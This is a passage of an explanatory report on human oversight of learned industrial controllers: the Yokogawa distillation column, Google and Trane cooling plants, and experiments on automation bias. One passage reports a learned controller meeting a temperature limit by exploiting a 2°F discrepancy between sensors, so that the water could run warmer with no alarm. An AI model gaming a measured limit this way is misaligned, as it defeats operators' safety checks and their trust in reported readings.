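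Yokogawa often says that FKDPP needs only about 30 trials. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of its inventors, explained in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* (2022) that the company's knowledge of plant control greatly reduces the calculation needed. But the 30 trials don't include the search for inputs and settings that work. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, which tests a related method on the simulated vinyl acetate process, attributes a large part of the set-up time to this kind of trial and error. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a consultant at Yokogawa, estimates that a whole project takes one to two years.

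### From the simulator to the valves

The work at Yokkaichi began in August 2020, with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. The team first built a simulator of the column to train the policy. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement describes a simulator built from the plant's design information, whereas Sakura refers to actual plant data. The team may have used both. The difference matters because operating data reflect the effects of worn valves and dirty heat exchangers, which design documents leave out.

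Engineers then checked the policy's choices against past records, including periods when problems occurred, and against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. They retrained the model if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear. The engineers needed to explain the valve movements they saw in terms of heat, flow and level, as they would when judging a colleague's decisions, but they did not need to read the model's parameters. Such a review covers only the situations in the records and the simulator.

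For about six months after that, the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the settings they accepted into the DCS. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operators were in the loop.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much they could have reviewed. The companies don't say how often the policy made a recommendation, so the table assumes it did so as often as the operators made decisions. It also assumes that the column ran without a break for 26 weeks and counts a joint setting for both valves as one decision.

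| Pattern of review | Decisions in 26 weeks |
|---|---|
| Every 15 minutes, day and night | 17,472 |
| Every 10 minutes, day and night | 26,208 |
| Every 15 minutes, one eight-hour shift on weekdays | 4,160 |

Gopalakrishnan reports that the operators' adjustments were 10 to 15 minutes apart, which is the reason for the second row. If five crews shared the work in the first row equally, each crew saw about 3,500 decisions. These are large numbers, but 15 minutes is long enough to think about a valve setting. Speed was therefore not an obstacle to approving each output, although it makes this hopeless with a fast machine controller.

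However, the weather and the raw material change only over hours or days, so the decisions were not independent tests. If each day counts as one test, 182 days without a bad recommendation would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with bad recommendations on about one day in 60. The six months also covered only part of the year. The companies do not say how many recommendations the operators rejected or why, which would show more about the quality of the review than how long it lasted.

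On 17 January 2022 the team let the policy set the valves directly, and the operators' role changed from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Sakura's principle was that the model should never be the only safety barrier. Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and return to ordinary DCS operation, and the team had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

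The external limits are needed because training cannot guarantee that a policy respects a boundary. Gopalakrishnan describes a coded penalty in FKDPP that grows as the process moves away from the desired outcome. This penalty discourages bad moves during training but, unlike a fixed limit, does not rule them out in operation. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls such hard constraints a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control.

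### Thirty-five days and four years

The policy ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), until 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or off-specification product. The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance. After the restart, the trial continued for about a year, during which outside temperatures varied by some 40°C, and ENEOS Materials officially adopted the system in March 2023. According to Sakura, it has now been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

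The absence of off-specification product is weaker evidence than it seems. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the column had already met its specifications most of the time, apart from brief upsets, and that quality during the test equalled that of average periods of normal operation. The main gains were in labour and energy.

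The companies report a steam saving of about 40 percent. Yokogawa (2023) says in a footnote that this is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, an article by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, apply the 40 percent to the column's steam consumption. These may be different amounts of steam. If, say, half of the column's steam was used to maintain the level, a 40 percent cut in that half would save 20 percent overall. Neither source gives the amount of steam in tonnes or says how the companies allowed for differences in weather and production between the periods compared.

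The accounts also differ on which policy was running. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could remain in use after the maintenance shutdown despite modifications to the plant, and Donepudi and colleagues say it resumed without retraining. According to the case study, a new and more stable version began operation in April 2022, after Yokogawa had studied the first one's behaviour. Perhaps the old model worked after the restart and the team replaced it anyway. In any case, the four-year record and the operators' experience probably cover more than one policy.

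### Calls from the control room

During the 35 days, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. In Yokogawa's case study, he recalls that they were a little nervous because it operated the valves in ways they had not thought of. He says they are now comfortable with it. A colleague says that FKDPP, unlike a person, can operate two valves at the same time, and that people gain new know-how by watching it.

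The timing of the calls is surprising because they came after the six months of manual entry, which in Sakura's view had helped operators understand and trust the model. One possible reason is that operators could skip a recommendation they disliked while entering settings by hand, and nobody then saw what the policy would have done next. The policy may also have acted more often once it controlled the valves directly. Or the engineers may have been able to explain the unusual moves but not passed the explanations on to every shift.

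The callers did what good supervisors should do when they noticed behaviour that did not fit their experience and checked with somebody who knew more. They could have stopped the AI themselves, but they asked permission first. Hasegawa reports that the project would count as a success only if the column ran for at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control, so an operator who pressed stop on day 20 would have ruined the demonstration. Nobody says that this pressure influenced anyone, and the calls may all have been false alarms. But the pressure is a reason to be careful about using "without a manual takeover" as a measure of how well the policy behaved.

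The change from nervous calls to later comfort could reflect familiarity, trust or understanding. An operator who is familiar with the policy is no longer surprised by a strange valve movement, and one who trusts it leaves it running. Familiarity and trust can grow simply because nothing bad happens, but understanding requires the operator to predict roughly what the policy will do next and to recognise a movement that makes no sense for the state of the column.

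The interviews are evidence that operators became familiar with the policy and came to trust it. The remark about new know-how suggests that they also learned something about the column, for instance that moving two valves at once can save heat without upsetting the level, but it does not show that they learned how the policy fails. If the level sensor began to drift and the policy responded with an odd combination of valve settings, an operator in January 2022 might have picked up the telephone. After years in which odd combinations turned out well, he would have good reason to assume that this one will too.

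Engineers could test the operators directly on the plant's simulator by running it with the policy in control and adding a stuck valve or a drifting sensor to some of the runs. They could then count how many faults the operators catch in time and how often they stop the policy when it is working properly. Neither company reports such a test in its accounts of the project.

Stopping the AI also requires someone who can take over. On many loops the fallback is a PID controller, but conventional control had never managed these two valves, so a person must again adjust them about every 15 minutes. Operators who worked there in 2021 know how to do this, but those who arrived later have had little chance to learn unless the plant gives them practice on the simulator.

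The companies' descriptions of the operators' remaining work vary. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, another Yokogawa vice president, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the operator no longer needed to do anything. Kanokogi had said a year earlier that staff still had to monitor the process from the control room, as with any other controller. Some work evidently remains, because the plant's staff want to narrow the variation in level from plus or minus 5 percent to about 2 to reduce the operators' workload further.

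### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly everything known about the column comes from its owner and the vendor. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article, and a Yokogawa vice president wrote the one in Chemical Processing. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* relies on the companies' statements, and Process Worldwide's *Next-Gen Control Technology AI Autonomously Runs Chemical Plant for 35 Days* cites a press release as its source. The professor from Nara who praises the result in both announcements helped develop the algorithm.

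The Japanese government's involvement was not an outside test either. FDMA (2021), a summary from Japan's fire and disaster management agency, lists the project as one of seven examples of reliability assessment, but it appeared ten months before the policy took direct control. Tanoguchi says Yokogawa checked the model against Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety, but managers from both companies had sat on the committee that wrote those guidelines.

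Nobody outside the project has checked the steam saving, the number of interventions or the operators' ability to catch a fault. The central claim is still plausible, because a company has little reason to keep a controller for four years if it spoils the product, and the owner bears the loss when something goes wrong.

One member of the production team says the current model is 100 percent reliable, but doesn't say what he counts as a failure. If Sakura is right that the model caused no problems in four years, and if the chance of a failure stayed constant, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.75 per year at 95 percent confidence, or one failure every 16 months on average. The staff member's plan is more cautious than his 100 percent figure, since the team will go back to the current model if the new one they are building doesn't work.

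Later uses of FKDPP could show whether the result carries over to other plants. Gopalakrishnan mentions a trial at the oil company Aramco, in which several learned policies controlled a facility together. He also mentions a Japanese craft brewer, where fermentation time fell from 336 to 240 hours. Both reports come from the vendor and concern performance. He does not describe how operators reviewed the policies or what they did when a policy surprised them.

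Donepudi and colleagues describe a newer procedure in which software generates the simulator from two years of process records. This should save engineers a lot of work, but the records contain mainly what operators did, so the simulator has little basis for predicting the effects of valve movements that no operator tried. At Yokkaichi the policy's unusual movements apparently worked. With a simulator of the newer kind, process engineers would have to examine such movements especially closely, because its predictions are least reliable there.

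## Google's cooling plants and the move from advice to automatic control

At Google's data centres, as at Yokkaichi, software for a time gave advice and people carried it out. This arrangement ended because the operators found it too much work and asked for automatic control.

In 2014, the Google engineer Jim Gao reported that neural networks trained on existing sensor data could model how efficiently a data centre uses energy. His colleague Joe Kava wanted the model only to advise engineers. "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations," he said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*.

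Two years later, Google and its AI company DeepMind tested such recommendations on a live data centre. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three groups of neural networks. One group predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy use of the whole building divided by that of its computers. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could avoid recommendations that would break an operating limit.

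Evans and Gao report that cooling used 40 percent less energy and that overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers, fell by 15 percent. The two figures are compatible if cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, for example, a 15 percent cut in overhead would lower the PUE to 1.102 and total electricity use by 1.6 percent. Their published graph covers one typical day of testing, when PUE fell after engineers turned the recommendations on and rose after they turned them off. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), the 40 percent claim was later criticized because it lacked peer review and reproducibility.

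### Why the operators wanted automation

The operators learned from the advice, for instance, that spreading the cooling load over more machines can save energy. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, as Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, or "with less operator overhead", as DataCenterNews Asia quotes it.

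The automatic system that Google announced in August 2018 works in five-minute cycles, or 96 per eight-hour shift. If the earlier advice came as often and covered twelve settings, an operator would have had to check and enter 1,152 values per shift. The operators had time to think about each decision, as at Yokkaichi, but left the control loop because of the amount of work. A single "accept all" button would have saved the typing, but somebody would still have had to judge 96 sets of values, and would probably have started approving them unread.

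### One control cycle

Gamble and Gao describe the following sequence:

1. Software in Google's cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
4. It looks for the actions that use the least energy and checks them against a list of safety limits defined by the operators.
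5. The cloud sends the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits.
6. The local control system carries them out.

Gamble and Gao call the two checks against limits two-layer verification. The second check still works if the cloud software has a bug or the message arrives garbled, because it runs on different equipment. It does not catch a mistake that is in both lists, such as a temperature limit that is too high for the servers.

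Google lists eight safety mechanisms, including two-layer verification and the confidence estimate. The software continuously monitors whether the plant stays within its safety limits. If the plant exceeds them, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes in the equipment. The cloud and the plant stay in constant communication. Conventional rules remain available as a backup, and a human command always overrides the AI. Operators can leave AI control at any time without giving a reason, and the plant then returns to the conventional rules.

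At launch, the plants used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than before AI control. Nine months later, the figure was around 30 percent. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples. A comparison with the past can't separate the effect of the additional data from the effects of weather, repairs and software changes.

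Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. It planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao don't estimate how much more energy a wider range would have saved. The gap between 40 and 30 percent doesn't measure this, because the first figure comes from a test at one site and the second is an average over several months of routine control.

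### Two commercial sites with Trane

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a more careful comparison. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems. The two sites were a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

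Both sites have chillers, which are large refrigerators that cool water for the building, and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors by evaporation. Conventional rules determine which machines run and what their set points are. PID loops then adjust the equipment to reach those set points, as Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) explain in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*. The learned controller took over from the rules and left the PID loops in place. Every five minutes it sent twelve values, such as the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run.

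The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant at each site on alternate days for about three months. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the saving over an average plant may be larger. But the controller saved most in cool weather and at low demand, when the equipment has spare capacity and can be run in more ways. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they provide little evidence about savings in a hot summer.

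Savings also grew during these tests. Luo and colleagues suggested better predictions from more data, software fixes, and autumn weather as possible reasons, but could not separate their effects.

### What the staff and engineers supplied

The sites had less than a year of records, nearly all collected under the conventional rules, which kept many settings constant. A neural network could therefore predict energy use quite accurately from the weather and the demand without using the settings. It would score well in an ordinary accuracy test but be useless for choosing a setting.

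The engineers discovered this by asking cooling specialists which relationships the model should capture. For example, at a cooling load of about 700 kilowatts, two chillers use more electricity than one, but at 2,800 kilowatts they use less. The engineers checked these relationships against the records and turned a few dozen of them into tests. Each test changed one setting in the model's input and compared the predicted effect with the expected one. The combined score became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

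To improve the score, the engineers reduced the model's inputs from 176 measurements to 50. They also trained it only on data from the days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional rules. They gave up on having the model decide how many chillers to run and wrote a rule for this by hand, because a chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the model's horizon was only 15 minutes.

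Trane and the facility managers supplied the limits, 59 on actions and 24 on measurements. The managers had never had to write their knowledge down in this form. They could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but could not list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the conventional controller took routinely. The engineers found these by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax the limits.

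### Limits on actions and limits on predictions

A limit on an action restricts the commands the software can send. At one of the sites, a chiller's set point had to stay between 40 and 52°F (4.4 and 11.1°C). The software considers only commands within this range, which guarantees that it never sends one outside it. This does not guarantee the result, because if a pump fails, the building can get too warm even when every command is within its limits.

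A limit on a future measurement restricts the result itself. An example is that the chilled water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C) at any time in the next 15 minutes. The temperature also depends on the weather, the people in the building and earlier commands, so the software has to predict it. Luo and colleagues used ten neural networks with the same structure but different starting weights. They allowed an action only if

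μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and u is the limit. The engineers choose α, which sets the safety margin, and here it was 1. If the average prediction is 44.6°F and the standard deviation is 0.3, the sum is 44.9 and the action passes. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the sum is 45.2 and the software rejects the action, although the average is the same.

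The controller is therefore more cautious when the networks disagree. But all ten were trained on data from the same plant, so they may all give the same wrong answer in a heatwave unlike any in that data. During the tests, the learned controller kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

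Even when the model predicts correctly, it predicts a sensor's reading, which may differ from the actual temperature. In some cases, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the limit of 45°F applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which still gave a reading of 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the pipe's sensor is right, but if the chiller's sensor is right, the water is 2°F too warm and no alarm will sound. The adjustment also stops working when a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, and the model then needs new data to learn the change.

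Checks before an action therefore can't replace monitoring afterwards. A local control system can always reject a forbidden set point, but an error in a predicted temperature can be detected only by measuring the actual temperature.

### Supervising the limits and the mode

At the Trane sites, conventional rules controlled the equipment by default. The learned controller took over only when an operator flipped a switch in the building management system. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or could not find a permitted action. Either side could also switch off the learned controller if uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

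Operators in both projects supervised the limits and the mode of control, but individual actions took effect without their approval. Baum and Laux would place these operators on the loop, with part of their work done in advance. The operators make far fewer decisions than someone who approves every action, but each decision requires more knowledge.

An operator deciding when to leave AI control has to tell an unusual but sensible action from a fault. Google's operator Dan Fuenffinger was amazed to see the system use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A less experienced colleague might have switched it off. The Trane controller was harder to judge, because in 5 percent of its decisions, or about 14 times in a full day, it deliberately tried an action that looked promising but uncertain. An operator who doesn't know about these experiments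 may be unable to tell them from faults. Chervonyi and colleagues note that engineers have to negotiate such experiments with the facility's staff, who often want the controller to stop experimenting early. The engineers also retrained the model daily, so its behavior could change from one week to the next.

Setting the limits is closer to process engineering. It requires knowing which limits protect the equipment and which are only habits, how the limits affect each other, and which sensors to trust. The Trane managers could not supply all of this in one meeting. They learned what was missing when the controller did something unexpected, so people need to be able to revise the limits after the system goes into service.

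The fallback demands less of operators than at Yokkaichi, where a person has to take over two valves, because a cooling plant returns to rules that have run it before. The Trane tests alternated days between AI control and the rules, which also showed regularly that the rules still worked. A plant that stays under AI control for years has no such check unless its staff switch back from time to time, and people who only watch may lose attention in the meantime.

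### Is Google's system reinforcement learning?

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) counts the Trane tests as reinforcement learning in the field, but as two experiments rather than a broad rollout. He excludes Google's data centres unless a public primary source establishes that they use reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, the method behind advanced process control. Gamble and Gao's description fits either method, because the model in predictive control may also be a neural network. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm "similar" to Google's, and Chervonyi and colleagues list Google's system among the applications of reinforcement learning. Both teams worked at DeepMind, so their statements are some evidence that the system uses reinforcement learning, but neither paper documents the data-centre software.

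Later accounts are often less accurate. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the 2016 result as a 40 percent saving across Google's global fleet, achieved through reinforcement learning. Evans and Gao had reported a test at a live data centre and a plan to use the system more widely.

The name makes little difference to the operators. The Trane controller also searched up to 100,000 possible actions at a time and predicted the results of each. An engineer can compare such a prediction with the temperature measured 15 minutes later, but a network that turns measurements directly into a command provides no prediction to check.

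### Learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Most research on learned cooling still takes place in simulators. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control, including some that schedule computing work. Eighteen used only simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a production site. The classification relies on abstracts, so the counts may be inexact. Ullah and colleagues also found that the reported savings of different methods overlap almost completely, so the methods cannot be ranked.

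Energy savings from a controller should be judged alongside the temperatures it maintains. *LC-Opt* (2025) tested learned controllers in a simulated liquid-cooling plant. One reduced the average power of the cooling towers by 8 percent compared with conventional rules, but it kept temperatures in the ideal range only 65 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent under the rules. A version that could also move the valves saved as much power and kept temperatures in range as often as the rules did.

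Newer projects range from simulations to use in a production data centre. Researchers at Penn State built the equipment's operating ranges into their controller and tested it on a simulated data centre in Houston, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%*. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a trial due to start in July 2026, in which software will predict server heat and control the cooling. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which a controller trained on recorded data achieved savings of 14 to 21 percent in a production data centre.

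The largest of these deployments comes from a vendor, Phaidra, whose press release (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning controller for liquid-cooled clusters of AI processors, including some at the cloud company CoreWeave. Thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds, but the coolant takes three to five minutes to show the change, so a PID loop reacts late. Phaidra's controller reads the electrical power of the server racks and changes the coolant's set point in under 10 seconds. The company reports 75 to 80 percent less temperature overshoot than with well-tuned PID loops and says it is extending the system throughout CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

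Nobody can review a set point in 10 seconds, so a system that only advises operators is no longer an option for this task. Phaidra also wants data centres to run their cooling water warmer, because operators now overcool it as a safety margin against sudden heat. Warmer water would save energy but leave less time to respond if the controller failed, so the engineer who approves it is also deciding how much time there will be. Suppose the coolant must stay below 45°C and warms by 1°C per minute after a failure. The operators or the fallback would have ten minutes if the coolant started at 35°C, but five if it started at 40°C.

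## Experiments in simulated control rooms on attention, trust and skill

At Yokkaichi and in Google's cooling plants, people watch a controller that rarely needs intervention and take over when it does. Process plants worked this way long before they used machine-learned components. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this arrangement is harder on people than it looks, and psychologists have since tested parts of her explanation in simulated control rooms.

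### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the others to the operator. The operator also has to check that the automatic system works, and take over or call someone more experienced when it doesn't. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw problems with both of these jobs.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much, and makes the process swing around the target. Operators who stop practising lose their feel for how much to adjust and when, so after some years of watching, a formerly skilled operator may control the plant like a beginner. They also find it harder to interpret what they see, since a swing in the level may come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. But they take over only when something has gone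 wrong, and the plant then needs better control than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way, as people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems of her time were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

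An operator in control keeps a running picture of the plant in mind. In manually controlled plants, operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over starts without this picture and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

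She also thought that if a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, then no person can check its decisions in real time. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. Leins and Kaspersen made much the same point about AI 38 years later.

An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose that 10 litres per second flow steadily into the water tank from the first section. When the outlet valve is clean, the PID loop keeps it 50 percent open to hold the level at 1.5 metres. As scale builds up, the loop opens the valve further to maintain that level. When each percent of opening releases 0.15 litres per second, the valve is 67 percent open. When each percent releases only 0.11 litres per second, the valve reaches its limit of 90 percent and the level begins to rise. An operator who watches only the level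 therefore sees no sign of trouble until the controller can no longer correct it. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor their own actions for unusual movements, such as the slow opening of this valve, and to fail obviously.

Bainbridge's remedies for lost skill were practice on simulators and, where possible, a short period of manual control in every shift. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, so half an hour of manual control would give each shift practice in only about two decisions. Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where the night shift found its own solution by switching the process to manual when managers were absent.

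Her paper contains no original experiment and relies mostly on other people's research on process operators and pilots. She predicts that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Too few events and too many alarms

Alarms relieve operators of constant watching, but during an upset a plant can produce far more alarms than they can use. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Afterwards, liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. In the 11 minutes before an explosion damaged the refinery later that day, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to the investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

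An alarm went off every 2.4 seconds. If each of the two operators had needed 30 seconds to understand an alarm and decide what to do, together they could have dealt with 44. Alarm floods are an old problem, and this plant had no learned component, but every runtime monitor on a learned component adds another source of alarms.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as another accident in which operators had too many alarms and too much to do. They say people may need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. In the earlier example of a badly behaved policy on the tank, the operator had five minutes between the alarm and the float switch. A wrong valve position on one tank is easier to understand than a refinery in trouble, but this estimate makes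 five minutes look less adequate.

Good design might give operators back some of that time. Johnsen and Park recommend displays that people can understand at a glance, alarms based on an analysis of the operator's tasks, early tests with users, and an assessment of boredom as well as overload. They draw on accident reports, interviews, workshops and earlier research, but don't measure how many more faults operators catch with such displays. Bainbridge doubted that displays would cure inattention, since nobody will watch even a good one if the computer almost never fails. She also wondered whether operators learn less about a process when the display is so clear that they don't have to think.

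### Following a wrong diagnosis

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied how people check an automated aid in AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five automatic subsystems keep the cabin air within limits. Now and then a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. The participant has to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair.

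When a fault occurs, an automated aid announces it and proposes a diagnosis. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appears only after a mouse click and disappears after ten seconds. They also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking competes with other work. The researchers decide beforehand when the aid, which is not a learned component, will be wrong, so everyone gets the same error at the same moment.

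Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everybody worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, one group continued by hand and the other three had an aid. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults in these blocks, but misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

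| Help from the aid | Correct diagnoses of regular faults, blocks 2 to 4 | Students who got the extra fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | about 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of repair steps | about 100% | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, list and automatic repair after approval | about 100% | 5 of 14 |

Wrong advice from the aids misled 18 of 42 students on a fault that nearly everyone without an aid diagnosed correctly. The three aids did not differ significantly in how many students they misled. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as these students did, and errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not report it. Both often result from complacency, which means insufficient checking.

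The aid still reduced the total number of errors. Students without it misdiagnosed 9 percent of the 18 regular faults, or about 1.6 faults each. Students with it misdiagnosed almost none of these, but 43 percent of them misdiagnosed the single extra fault. If all errors were equally serious and people kept trusting the aid to the same degree, it would have to be wrong about one time in five before students did better without it. In a plant, however, a model with a particular weakness gives every shift the same wrong advice, whereas operators who work by hand make different mistakes on different days.

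Of the 18 misled students, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who noticed the error had spent more time on each reading than before, while those who missed it had gone through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this failure to notice "looking-but-not-seeing". A plant's records of which screens its operators opened would therefore not prove that anyone had understood them.

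The last block tested Bainbridge's claim about manual skill. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults or listed the repair steps kept the oxygen within its limits better than in the first block, thanks to practice. Students whose aid had also carried out the repairs did slightly worse than in the first block. No group became worse at diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues describe the effect as weak, and it appeared after only two hours with the aid. The result suggests that people lose, or fail to develop, the particular skill that the automation takes over.

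### Training with failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing a diagnostic aid fail works better than only hearing that it can. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, and warned all of them that the aid could fail. For about half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed.

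The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to raise the alarm before a reading went beyond its outer limit, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults. Those who had seen it miss faults had also kept a closer watch while nothing was wrong, opening about 19 readings a minute instead of 14. Having experienced one real failure, the students who had only heard the warning did nearly as well as the others when the aid missed another fault later, with 22 percent missing it compared with 18 percent.

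At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it. Students who had learned in training that the aid could miss a fault were just as likely to follow it as the others. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault. People evidently learn to distrust only the function that failed.

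Training in which the aid gives a wrong diagnosis does help people reject later ones. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students, all of whom had first passed a 45-minute test without the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the beginning of the session, and gave all of them one at the end. Of the 44 students who had already seen it fail, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper reports the same experiment as its second, so it is not independent confirmation.

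The early failure had a lasting effect on the students' behaviour. Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, the ones who had seen it fail opened 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others, and didn't take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as it gave correct diagnoses, but never reached the others' level.

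In this experiment, 20 percent of students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, compared with 43 percent in the experiment with four groups and 74 percent in Bahner's. The experiments differed in training and in details of the aid, so none of these figures can serve as an estimate for a real control room. Comparisons within each experiment are more informative because the groups differed in only one respect.

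*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. This is relevant to operators, who know their plant much better than students know a simulated spacecraft after a day or two. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment with pilots who had to respond to ice on their aircraft. Correct advice helped them, but with wrong advice they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit.

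The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Reichenbach and colleagues' result if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students still followed the wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid fail. For a plant manager, a fall from 9 errors to 2 would be well worth an afternoon of training, as long as nobody assumes that a trained operator will always catch the aid's mistakes.

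The short sessions are a more serious limitation. Some of Reichenbach and colleagues' students received 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others received 20, with no clear difference between the groups. Twenty faults took two hours in the experiment, but would take nearly five months in a plant with one such fault a week, and a good component might go for years without a visible error. The students were also busy throughout, so the experiments show little about boredom. After years with a reliable policy, an operator may be less attentive than any student in these tests, but may also know the process well enough to notice an odd movement at once.

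### More automation, more to lose

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation, including some by the Berlin group. More automation generally improved performance while everything worked, but it also tended to leave people less aware of the system's state and worse at controlling it after the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information.

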